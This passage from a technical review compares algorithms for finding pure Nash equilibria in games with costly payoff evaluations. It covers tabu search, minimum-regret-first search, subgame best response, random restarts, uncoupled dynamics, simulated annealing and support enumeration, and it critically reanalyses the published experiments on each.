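| Random, 5 players, 10 strategies | 100,000 | 46 | 41.8% (34.8%) | 37.1% (31.4%) |
| Congestion, 4 players, 16 strategies | 65,536 | 61 | 0.10% (0.10%) | 0.15% (0.15%) |

In the smaller random games, the difference between the methods could easily be due to chance (p = 0.18). In the larger ones, minimum-regret-first search saves about 4,700 evaluations on average, or about three days if each evaluation takes a minute. Jordan and colleagues give a p-value of 0.000035 for this difference. But the 1,200 runs per method come from only 12 games, and results varied drastically from game to game. If the test treated the runs as independent, it overstates the evidence that the difference would hold in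 12 new games.

The averages also combine fairly quick searches with failures. In three of the 12 smaller games, each with only one equilibrium, tabu search rarely confirmed it. Jordan and colleagues scored each run that timed out as the largest number of steps that minimum-regret-first search could have needed. If we count those three games as full exploration, tabu search averaged about 36% exploration in the other nine. Someone running it on an unknown game could not tell whether it would succeed. Minimum-regret-first search also had a bad game, in which it needed nearly the whole table on average, but it did finish.

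The scoring rule favors tabu search because a failed run leaves the user without an equilibrium, however many evaluations the rule counts for it. But the rule also puts tabu search at a disadvantage, since many of the failed runs would have succeeded if restarted from a new profile.

Jordan and colleagues also plotted the lowest regret that each method had confirmed after exploring a given share of the table. Minimum-regret-first search was clearly better at both sizes, confirming low-regret profiles much earlier. This is because tabu search leaves a profile where one player could gain a little as soon as that player's turn comes, usually before evaluating the other deviations. Minimum-regret-first search stays with such a profile as long as nothing better is available. This is the more important result of the experiment for anyone who can use an approximate equilibrium or whose game has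 no exact one.

### A test that barely needs a search

In the congestion games, tabu search evaluated about 66 profiles on average (0.10% of 65,536), a third fewer than the roughly 98 that minimum-regret-first search needed. This is weaker evidence for tabu search than it appears, because even a search that starts on an equilibrium needs 61 evaluations to confirm it, one for the profile itself and 15 for each of the four players' alternatives. Any move after the first can add as many as 15 evaluations, so the average leaves room for little more than one move per run.

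These games have a potential function, so best responses can't cycle and the tabu list has no effect. Jordan and colleagues included them because they expected best responses to do well there, and they call the difference "practically negligible". The comparison is a fair test of whether minimum-regret-first search wastes effort on easy games, and it wastes very little.

### Subgame best response

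Kiekintveld compared tabu search and minimum-regret-first search with two other methods. Random selection evaluates profiles in random order until it happens to have evaluated some equilibrium and all the deviations from it. Subgame best response, which is Kiekintveld's own method, keeps a small set of strategies for each player instead of a single active profile:

1. Start with one strategy per player.
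2. Find an equilibrium of the subgame formed by the current strategies, pure if there is one and mixed otherwise.
3. Check whether a player has a better reply to it outside the subgame. If so, add the best such reply to that player's strategies and return to step 2.
4. If no player has one, the equilibrium of the subgame is also an equilibrium of the whole game.

The method needs no tabu list, because strategies that would form a loop end up in the subgame together. If the subgame is allowed to keep growing, the method always finds an equilibrium, at the latest when the subgame becomes the whole game.

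In the 3-by-3 game, the search starts with T and L, and the column player goes first. The column player's best reply adds C, and the row player's best reply to C adds M. The resulting subgame, the upper left block, has no pure equilibrium. In its mixed equilibrium, each player chooses between two strategies with equal probability and averages 1.5. A player who switched to B or R would get 0, so the search ends after evaluating eight of the nine profiles. It misses (B,R), the pure equilibrium, where both players get 3.

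Subgame best response may stop at any equilibrium, pure or mixed, so it solves an easier problem than the other methods. Its results are not comparable with theirs for a user who needs a pure equilibrium.

### Two players with 25 or 100 strategies

Kiekintveld's games all have two players. There were 500 games of each type at the smaller size, mostly 25 strategies per player, and 100 games of each type with 100 strategies. Each method ran twice on each game. Besides types already familiar from earlier sections, the experiment included two others:

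- In a local-effect game, the payoff from a strategy depends on how many players choose it or certain related strategies.
- In a factored game, each player makes two choices. One belongs to a random game against the opponent, and the other adds a fixed payoff that the opponent can't affect.

The next table gives the average number of profiles evaluated at the smaller size. Confirming a pure equilibrium takes at least 49 profiles, or 61 in the congestion games, where players have 31 strategies.

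| Game | Profiles | Random selection | Tabu search | Minimum-regret-first | Subgame best response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 625 | 614 | 378 | 375 | 263 |
| Zero-sum | 625 | 625 | 625 | 625 | 548 |
| Factored (5 × 5) | 625 | 615 | 241 | 241 | 111 |
| Local-effect | 625 | 604 | 75 | 75 | 74 |
| Supermodular | 625 | 612 | 85 | 85 | 131 |
| Congestion | 961 | 944 | 91 | 96 | 91 |

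The results below are for games with 100 strategies per player. Each game has 10,000 profiles, and confirming a pure equilibrium requires evaluating at least 199 of them. For the factored games, the brackets give the size of the strategic choice, then the size of the independent choice.

| Game | Random selection | Tabu search | Minimum-regret-first | Subgame best response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
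| Random | 9,961 | 6,419 | 6,699 | 3,201 |
| Factored (25 × 4) | 9,958 | 4,183 | 4,373 | 1,220 |
| Factored (10 × 10) | 9,958 | 3,410 | 3,430 | 679 |
| Factored (4 × 25) | 9,951 | 2,111 | 2,078 | 404 |
| Local-effect | 9,919 | 302 | 310 | 307 |
| Supermodular | 9,917 | 348 | 527 | 1,288 |

All three guided methods beat random selection by a wide margin in the structured games, but random selection is a very weak baseline. To confirm an equilibrium in a 25-by-25 game, it must draw 49 particular profiles, which takes about 613 draws on average. This almost entirely explains the measured averages of 604 to 615. A random search that stopped to check promising profiles would have been a stronger baseline.

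Tabu search and minimum-regret-first search perform nearly equally well in almost all settings. The advantage that Jordan and colleagues found for minimum-regret-first search in large random games doesn't reappear here. When each player has 100 strategies, tabu search is slightly ahead, though these games have two players instead of the five in Jordan and colleagues' games.

The exception is large supermodular games, where the details of tabu search matter. Both tables report the best of several settings for each method and type of game. The standard version of tabu search, which computes exact best responses, needs 1,480 profiles in these games, close to the 1,512 of standard subgame best response. Tabu search needs 361 if the mover takes the first improvement found, and 348 if the mover tests at least ten deviations before accepting an improvement. An exact best response takes up to 99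 evaluations, so 1,480 profiles correspond to about 15 turns. Turns take far fewer evaluations when the mover accepts an improvement without looking for the best response, and the search has to evaluate all the alternatives only at the end, to confirm the equilibrium.

This saving does not carry over to other types of game. In the large local-effect games, accepting any improvement raises the average from 307 to 410. Exact best responses need only about three turns there, so there is little to save, and a player who accepts a smaller improvement may have to move again.

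Kiekintveld's other refinement was to test strategies with a high average payoff first. It mostly made little difference, but it made performance much worse when applied from the start, with almost no data. In large supermodular games, minimum-regret-first search then needed 2,564 profiles instead of 527. With only a few profiles evaluated, a strategy's average probably depends more on what the opponent happened to be playing than on the strategy itself.

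### Games without a pure equilibrium

When a method does not confirm an equilibrium, Kiekintveld counts the whole table as explored. This is accurate for tabu search and minimum-regret-first search, which would explore every entry in a game without a pure equilibrium. But the averages then reflect both the effort of finding an equilibrium and the share of games that have none.

The zero-sum row is the clearest example of this. Large random zero-sum games almost never have a pure equilibrium, so both methods score 625 out of 625, and the row doesn't measure how well they search.

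In the random games the effect is less visible but still large. By the standard formula for random two-player games, about 35% of those with 25 strategies per player have no pure equilibrium. These games add about 220 profiles to the average for any method that looks only for pure equilibria. Tabu search's average of 378 profiles therefore corresponds to an average of about 240, or 39% of the table, in the games with a pure equilibrium.

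The same correction applies to the other games with a random part. A factored game has a pure equilibrium exactly when its strategic part does.

| Game | Expected share without a pure equilibrium | What these games add to the average | Tabu search | Subgame best response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random, 25 strategies | 35% | 220 | 378 | 263 |
| Factored (5 × 5) | 28% | 180 | 241 | 111 |
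| Random, 100 strategies | 36% | 3,640 | 6,419 | 3,201 |
| Factored (25 × 4) | 35% | 3,530 | 4,183 | 1,220 |
| Factored (10 × 10) | 33% | 3,280 | 3,410 | 679 |
| Factored (4 × 25) | 26% | 2,580 | 2,111 | 404 |

In the last row, tabu search's average is below the expected contribution of the games without a pure equilibrium. This can happen because, with only 100 games, the number without an equilibrium can easily be five or six lower than expected. In the smaller factored games, where the sample is five times as large, tabu search needed roughly 90 profiles when a pure equilibrium existed.

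Most of subgame best response's lead in these games thus comes from cases with no pure equilibrium for its rivals to find. This is an advantage for anyone who will accept a mixed equilibrium, but it isn't evidence that growing a subgame finds pure equilibria faster. In games that always or nearly always have a pure equilibrium, the method was about level with the others or, in supermodular games, behind.

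The computation it needs also grows quickly with the number of players, which the experiment didn't vary. A subgame with l strategies for each of n players has lⁿ profiles, so with five strategies each, there are 25 profiles for two players and 3,125 for five.

### What a search can exploit

When payoffs are independent, no method can predict which deviations are likely to be profitable, and a search mostly just rules profiles out. After it has evaluated all ten strategies of one player against fixed opponents, only the profile with the highest payoff for that player can be an equilibrium. A profile with high payoffs for everyone is also more likely to be an equilibrium, but the search has to come across such a profile first.

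To check how much the methods gain from this, suppose a search evaluates profiles in random order and recognises an equilibrium as soon as it evaluates one. In a game with k equilibria, it finds the first after evaluating about 1/(k + 1) of the table on average. Of the 12 smaller games in the experiment by Jordan and colleagues, six had one equilibrium, five had two and one had three, so this search would need 41% of the table on average. Tabu search needed 52% and minimum-regret-first search 53%. In games with ten strategies per player, the random search would need 42% for a typical mix of games, while in the experiment tabu search needed 41.8% and minimum-regret-first search 37.1%.

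The comparison favours the imaginary search, because a real one must spend evaluations checking candidates. Still, the two methods were not much better at finding equilibria in these games than random guessing would be if it could recognise an equilibrium without checking.

*Learning Equilibria of Games via Payoff Queries* proves that for some zero-sum games with k strategies per player, any method must evaluate all k² strategy profiles to find an exact equilibrium, pure or mixed. The example is a version of matching pennies in which the row player wins if both players choose the same one of k strategies. Its only equilibrium gives every strategy the same probability. If a search skipped one profile, a different payoff there would mean that equal probabilities were no longer an equilibrium, so the search could not confirm its answer.

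Approximate equilibria take far fewer queries to find. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, two best responses are enough to find a profile of mixed strategies with regret at most 1/2. The row player starts with any strategy r, the column player's best reply is c, and the row player's best reply to c is r′. The row player then plays r and r′ with equal probability, and the column player plays c. Each player plays a best response half the time and can lose at most 1 the rest of the time. With k strategies each, this takes 2k − 1 queries, which is 199 of the 10,000 profiles when k = 100.

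Real games tend to have more structure than games with independently drawn payoffs. Kiekintveld's thesis includes a study of chaturanga, a four-player relative of chess, in which each player could use one of 17 computer strategies. Two strategies that combined a learned evaluation of positions with looking several moves ahead averaged 0.48 points per game, and the next best averaged 0.38. Both pure equilibria in the data used only these two strategies. A search that used these averages would have quickly found the region of the 83,521 profiles containing the equilibria.

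### Comparisons nobody has made

None of the 2008 experiments ran best responses with and without a tabu list on the same games, so they don't show what the list contributes. The theory of random games gives a partial answer. With five players and ten strategies each, plain best responses in a fixed rotation should reach an equilibrium in only about 3% of runs, or 4 to 5% if the game has one. If tabu search had done no better, the timeout rule would have pushed its average close to 100%. Its average was 41.8%, so the list must have broken most of the loops.

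Best-response dynamics can escape loops without a tabu list. In random games with five players, a random order of play escapes nearly all of them, but Jordan and colleagues had their players take turns in a fixed order. Kiekintveld's version of tabu search restarts from a random profile when it gets stuck, which would also help plain best-response dynamics escape loops. The useful experiment would compare tabu search, a random order without a list, and restarts without a list by the number of profiles each evaluates.

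The experiments have other limits. The largest game had 100,000 profiles, few enough to evaluate them all if each payoff takes a second. Only random and factored games required much searching, and those games had little that a search method could exploit. One research group at the University of Michigan, where minimum-regret-first search was developed, ran both comparisons. If anything, this makes the ties in Kiekintveld's tables more convincing, since the group had no stake in tabu search.

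Kiekintveld also tested the methods on choosing a good strategy after a fixed number of evaluations, rather than confirming an equilibrium. The tests used 1,000 random instances of each type of game. Each player had ten strategies and chose among them by a rule that allows for uncertainty about unevaluated payoffs. All three guided methods beat random selection in most settings, but none was consistently best. Subgame best response lost its advantage on this task. Its regret tended to rise with more evaluations, perhaps because it fell back on random selection once it had confirmed an equilibrium.

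No experiment since 2010 appears to have repeated the comparison between tabu search and minimum-regret-first search. In *Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis*, a survey of work on games with simulated payoffs, Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald (2024) describe both methods but report no newer test of one against the other. They expect such methods to do better in practice than worst-case results suggest, because a search may benefit from structure that the analyst doesn't know about.

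The only later test of tabu search against another method is a student project, Brown's *Computing Stable Outcomes in Congress and Beyond*. Brown applied tabu search to a model of the US Senate in which each senator's vote depends on the votes of others. With a hundred senators voting yes or no, the game has about 10³⁰ profiles. Tabu search found a single pure equilibrium up to 50 times faster than backtracking, which fixes the votes one at a time and undoes a choice when it cannot lead to an equilibrium. Payoffs in this model are quick to compute, so Brown measured running time instead of counting evaluations. The backtracking method was designed to find every equilibrium, which Brown's tabu search could not yet do.

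## Restarts, noise and other search methods

A search stuck in a cycle can restart from a new profile, make some moves at random, or look through sets of strategies instead of single profiles. Several of these methods provably find an equilibrium eventually, but they can take longer than checking the whole payoff table.

### Restarting from a random profile

Kiekintveld's tabu search restarts when it gets stuck. Lee, Hildebrand and colleagues (2026), in *Random-Restart Best-Response Dynamics for Large-Scale Integer Programming Games and Their Applications*, also use restarts, but with best-response dynamics and no tabu list. In an integer programming game, a strategy is a list of whole numbers that satisfies certain constraints, such as a choice of projects that fits a budget. With 100 possible projects, a player can have too many strategies for anyone to write out the payoff table. Optimisation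 software can still compute one best response at a time, so Lee and colleagues measure search effort by the number of best responses computed instead of the number of profiles examined.

Their method draws a random starting profile and lets the players best-respond one at a time, in a new random order each round. It stops when no player changes strategy for a whole round. If this hasn't happened after R rounds, it draws a new starting profile. The method needs this limit on rounds because recognising that play is in a trap is intractable in several classes of games.

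The players' next profile depends only on the current one and on new random draws, so each attempt is a run of a Markov chain. Let q be the chance that one attempt succeeds. As with Kiekintveld's restarts, q is positive in any game with an equilibrium if every profile can be the start. The chance that r independent attempts all fail is then (1 − q)ʳ, which tends to zero, and success takes 1/q attempts on average. Each attempt uses at most nR best responses for n players, so

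expected number of best responses ≤ nR/q.

In the 3-by-3 game of the earlier sections, q is 1/3, and a successful attempt needs at most two rounds. With R = 2, the bound is 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 best responses. With R = 20, it is 120, because a failed attempt cycles until it reaches the cap.

The formula puts no lower limit on q. Lee and colleagues construct a game with two players who each have M switches. Player 1 does best by copying player 2's pattern, and player 2 does best by copying player 1's pattern shifted by one place. Play settles only if shifting the pattern doesn't change it, so the switches must be all on or all off. The first mover's starting pattern doesn't matter, so an attempt succeeds only if the other player starts with one of these two patterns. This has probability 2/2ᴹ, or about 1 in 524,000 for 20 switches. Lee and colleagues give a lower chance, 1 in 4ᴹ, because they count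 only attempts that start with every switch off. Either way, the expected effort grows exponentially with M.

They also measured q in 40 small games with at least one pure equilibrium, by trying every starting profile. It averaged 0.96 in two-player games and 0.65 in three-player games. In the worst game, with three players and eight strategies each, only 45 of the 512 starts led to an equilibrium. The bound for this game is 341 best responses, or up to about 2,400 payoff evaluations if the method stores no payoffs. Filling in the whole payoff table would take 512 evaluations. Restarts are therefore worthwhile only in games whose payoff table is too large to fill in.

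### Restarts against an exact solver

For larger games, Lee and colleagues compared restarts with the zero-regret algorithm, an exact method. The algorithm looks for the profile with the highest total payoff and checks whether any player would deviate. If so, it adds a constraint that rules the profile out and repeats the search. Given enough time, it finds the best pure equilibrium or proves that there is none.

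The tests used 135 games, 27 of each type, with 2 to 30 players. In the inspection games, players choose which lakes to inspect for invasive species. In the knapsack games, they choose items under a weight limit and get a bonus or a penalty for each other player who chooses the same item. The exact solver had 30 minutes per game. The last column gives the average number of rounds that best-response dynamics took when players started with nothing selected.

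| Type of game | Solved by the exact solver | Solved with restarts | Rounds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inspection, one species | 11 | 27 | 2.0 |
| Inspection, several species | 3 | 23 | 4.0 |
| Knapsack, equal bonuses | 7 | 27 | 7.7 |
| Knapsack, varying bonuses | 5 | 27 | 8.6 |
| Knapsack, penalties | 7 | 24 | 29.5 |

Restarts found an equilibrium in 128 games, compared with 33 for the exact solver, and took less than 30 seconds on average for every type of game. But the exact solver had the harder task of finding the best equilibrium. In the seven games where restarts failed, the solver didn't find an equilibrium either, and nobody knows whether one exists.

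The cap was 20 rounds, so the averages in the first four rows suggest that most searches succeeded on the first attempt. This is evidence that best responses work well in these games, but it shows little about restarts. With equal bonuses, the game has an exact potential, so best responses can't cycle. Restarts matter more in the knapsack games with penalties. Lee and colleagues used smaller penalties than earlier studies because games with large penalties often have no pure equilibrium.

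In the study's motivating case, the 84 players are Minnesota counties that place boat inspection stations at lakes to keep out species such as zebra mussels. The data cover 9,182 lakes, and the model has 436 stations. A station at either end of a trip covers it, and each county counts only risky trips into its own lakes. Starting with no stations, best responses reached an equilibrium in five rounds and 425 seconds, or about one second per best response, again without a restart.

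The exact solver found no equilibrium in an hour. A combined method, which runs best-response dynamics from the solver's candidate profiles, found five equilibria, the first after 13 minutes. The best of these covers about 761,000 risky trips, counting a trip once for each species it could spread. The best statewide plan that Lee and colleagues found covers about 888,000. If counties also valued inspecting boats that leave their lakes, the number of trips covered would be an exact potential, and the best statewide plan would be an equilibrium.

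### Two rounds of memory

Restarting requires someone who can reset every player's strategy and see when all of them are satisfied. Players who know only their own payoffs can do neither. As an earlier section explained, no rule based only on a player's own payoffs and the current profile finds a pure equilibrium in every game that has one. Hart and Mas-Colell (2006), in *Stochastic uncoupled dynamics and Nash equilibrium*, prove that remembering one more round is enough. All players move at once, and each follows this rule:

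- If the last two profiles are identical and the player's own strategy is a best response, the player keeps it.
- Otherwise, the player picks one of their strategies at random, each with equal probability.

The proof divides the possible histories into four kinds.

| Last two profiles | What happens next |
| --- | --- |
| The same equilibrium twice | everyone stays there forever |
| An equilibrium, after a different profile | everyone picks at random and may repeat the equilibrium |
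| Not an equilibrium, after a different profile | everyone picks at random and may hit an equilibrium |
| The same non-equilibrium twice | at least one player picks at random, which may end the repetition |

From any history, play therefore has a positive chance of settling at an equilibrium within three rounds. There are only finitely many two-round histories, so play settles with probability one.

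With the extra round of memory, players can tell whether the profile has repeated, and they check whether they are satisfied only if it has. If the profile has changed, even satisfied players move at random, which breaks up loops where only one player wants to move.

The random moves also let play escape traps such as the upper left block of the 3-by-3 game, which a player can leave only by choosing their worst reply. Hart and Mas-Colell point out that players who never choose the worst strategy against the current profile cannot always reach an equilibrium.

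The rule can be very slow because random play has to reach the same equilibrium two rounds in a row. In the 3-by-3 game, this takes about 96 rounds on average from the upper left block, although the table has only nine cells. For five players with ten strategies each and a single equilibrium, it takes around ten billion rounds, although the table has only 100,000 profiles.

Two players whose best responses are always unique need to remember only one round. Each player keeps their strategy if it was a best response to the other's, and otherwise picks one at random. A player picking at random may pick their part of an equilibrium. The other player's only best response is then their own part of it, so they keep picking at random until they play it or the first player moves again. From the upper left block of the 3-by-3 game, this version takes 24 rounds on average.

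No search rule can be fast in every game if players initially know only their own payoffs. *The Communication Complexity of Uncoupled Nash Equilibrium Procedures* (Hart and Mansour, 2007) proves that the number of bits such players must exchange to reach a pure equilibrium can grow exponentially with the number of players. Each player can list the profiles at which their strategy is a best response, and an equilibrium is a profile on everybody's list. But with n players and m strategies each, every list has at least mⁿ⁻¹ entries, and a round of play reveals only one strategy per player.

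*Communication complexity of Nash equilibrium in potential games* (2020) notes that even among potential games, no dynamics of this kind can reach a pure equilibrium in every game in a reasonable time.

### Simulated annealing against best responses

Another way to use randomness is to accept some bad moves on purpose. Vorobeychik and Wellman (2008), in *Stochastic Search Methods for Nash Equilibrium Approximation in Simulation-Based Games*, apply simulated annealing to regret. From the current profile s, their method proposes a random profile t and estimates the regret of both. It moves to t if t has lower regret. Otherwise, it moves with probability

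exp(−(ε(t) − ε(s))/T),

where T is a temperature that falls towards zero. In the 3-by-3 game, moving from the upper left block, where regret is 1, to a neighbouring cell with regret 3 has a probability of 14% at temperature 1 and 2% at temperature 0.5.

Vorobeychik and Wellman prove that their simulated annealing method converges to the lowest regret in the game, and so to an equilibrium if there is one. The proof requires, among other conditions, that the payoffs be continuous and that the errors in the estimates shrink faster than the temperature. Iterated best response, in which players repeatedly switch to an estimated best response, has no such guarantee.

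Vorobeychik and Wellman compared iterated best response with a convergent method in a simulated auction with five bidders, where the highest bidder wins and pays their own bid. Each bidder knows only their own value for the item, and a strategy is a straight line that turns values into bids, so each player has infinitely many strategies, unlike in a finite game. They plot each method's regret after it has tested between 20 and 100 deviations. Iterated best response had lower regret, and they describe the convergent method as somewhat slow. Both methods did well in absolute terms, since the plot's scale ends at 0.045.

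The auction is a very favourable test for best responses. Suppose values are uniform between 0 and 1, and the search starts with everyone bidding their full value, as in the other experiments by Vorobeychik and Wellman. A bid of b beats all four rivals with probability b⁴, so a bidder with value v maximises (v − b)b⁴, which gives b = 4v/5. If the rivals also bid 4/5 of their values, the best bid is still 4v/5. The first best response is therefore the equilibrium, apart from estimation error. The comparison shows that a method with a convergence guarantee can be slow even in an easy game, but it doesn't test how either method handles cycles.

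Annealing was better than gradient-based search at both finding best responses and reducing regret. Gradient-based search estimates the direction in which the objective improves and moves that way. Vorobeychik and Wellman suggest that it uses much of its budget on estimating gradients and can get stuck at a local optimum.

### Searching over sets of strategies

A player's support is the set of strategies the player uses with positive probability. For a given pair of supports in a two-player game, a linear program can find an equilibrium with those supports or show that none exists. One can therefore look for an equilibrium by going through pairs of supports. In a pure equilibrium, each support contains a single strategy.

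*Simple Search Methods for Finding a Nash Equilibrium* (Porter, Nudelman and Shoham, 2005) gives an algorithm that tries support pairs of equal size first, starting with the smallest. It therefore begins by checking every profile for a pure equilibrium, and looks for mixed equilibria only if there is none. It always finds an equilibrium, but the number of support pairs grows roughly like 4ᵐ when each player has m strategies.

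To avoid testing most of these pairs, the algorithm removes strategies that cannot be part of an equilibrium. For example, if the row player uses only two rows, the column player will never use a column that gives a lower payoff than some other column in both rows. With 300 strategies per player and independent random payoffs, this leaves about six columns on average, and fewer than a million of the two billion pairs of supports with two strategies each.

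Porter and colleagues tested the algorithm on 24 types of two-player games from the GAMUT generator, with 300 strategies per player. For every type, its median running time was shorter than that of the Lemke–Howson algorithm, the standard method for two-player games. In games with independent random payoffs, the tested algorithm solved every test game with up to 1,000 strategies per player, while Lemke–Howson solved none with more than 600.

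Much of this speed comes from the test games. In many of the game types, more than half of the games have a pure equilibrium, which a pass through a stored payoff table finds quickly. The results therefore don't show that the algorithm would save payoff evaluations when each one is slow. The advantage also disappears when the two players' payoffs are strongly negatively correlated, because pure equilibria are then rare. At a correlation of −0.9, neither algorithm solved any game within 30 minutes.

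Ceppi, Gatti and colleagues (2010), in *Local Search Methods for Finding a Nash Equilibrium in Two-Player Games*, tested local search only on games that Lemke–Howson, the algorithm by Porter and colleagues and a third exact method had all failed to solve within two hours. Their search moves from one pair of supports to a similar one if this lowers the smallest total regret that the supports allow. This minimum is zero exactly when the supports contain an equilibrium.

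The search found an equilibrium within two hours in 96% of runs with 50 strategies per player, but in only 12% to 16% with 100. It still gave better approximate answers than the exact methods when stopped early. On one type of game with 100 strategies and payoffs between 0 and 1, its average regret after ten minutes was 0.0009, compared with 0.003 for the best exact method.

Ceppi and colleagues also compared ways of escaping local optima, where no neighbouring pair of supports is better. Random restarts worked best, and simulated annealing did worse. A tabu list of recently visited supports had no effect, probably because each pair has thousands of neighbours and the list excludes only a few of them. This search also minimises a single number, so it can't cycle through improving moves as players in a game can. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether tabu lists help best-response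 search.

### Guarantees and speed

As with Kiekintveld's restarts, a guarantee of success with probability one doesn't show that a method is faster than drawing profiles at random and checking them.

| Method | Guarantee | Evidence on speed | Can show that no pure equilibrium exists |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random restarts | finds a pure equilibrium with probability one if there is one | solved 128 of 135 large games, mostly without needing to restart | no |
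| Two rounds of memory | the same | slower than checking the table in the 3-by-3 game | no |
| Annealing on regret | converges to the lowest regret, under conditions | behind best responses in an easy auction | no |
| Small supports first | always finds an equilibrium, possibly mixed | fast when a pure equilibrium exists | yes, after its first stage |
| Local search over supports | none stated | 96% success with 50 strategies, 12% to 16% with 100 | no |

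The last column matters for deciding when to stop restarting. Lee and colleagues stopped after ten restarts. If q is 0.5, ten failures have a probability of about 1 in 1,000, so they are strong evidence that the game has no pure equilibrium. But in one of the knapsack games with penalties, only one of 200 random starts succeeded. With a q that low, ten attempts would all fail about 95% of the time even though an equilibrium exists.
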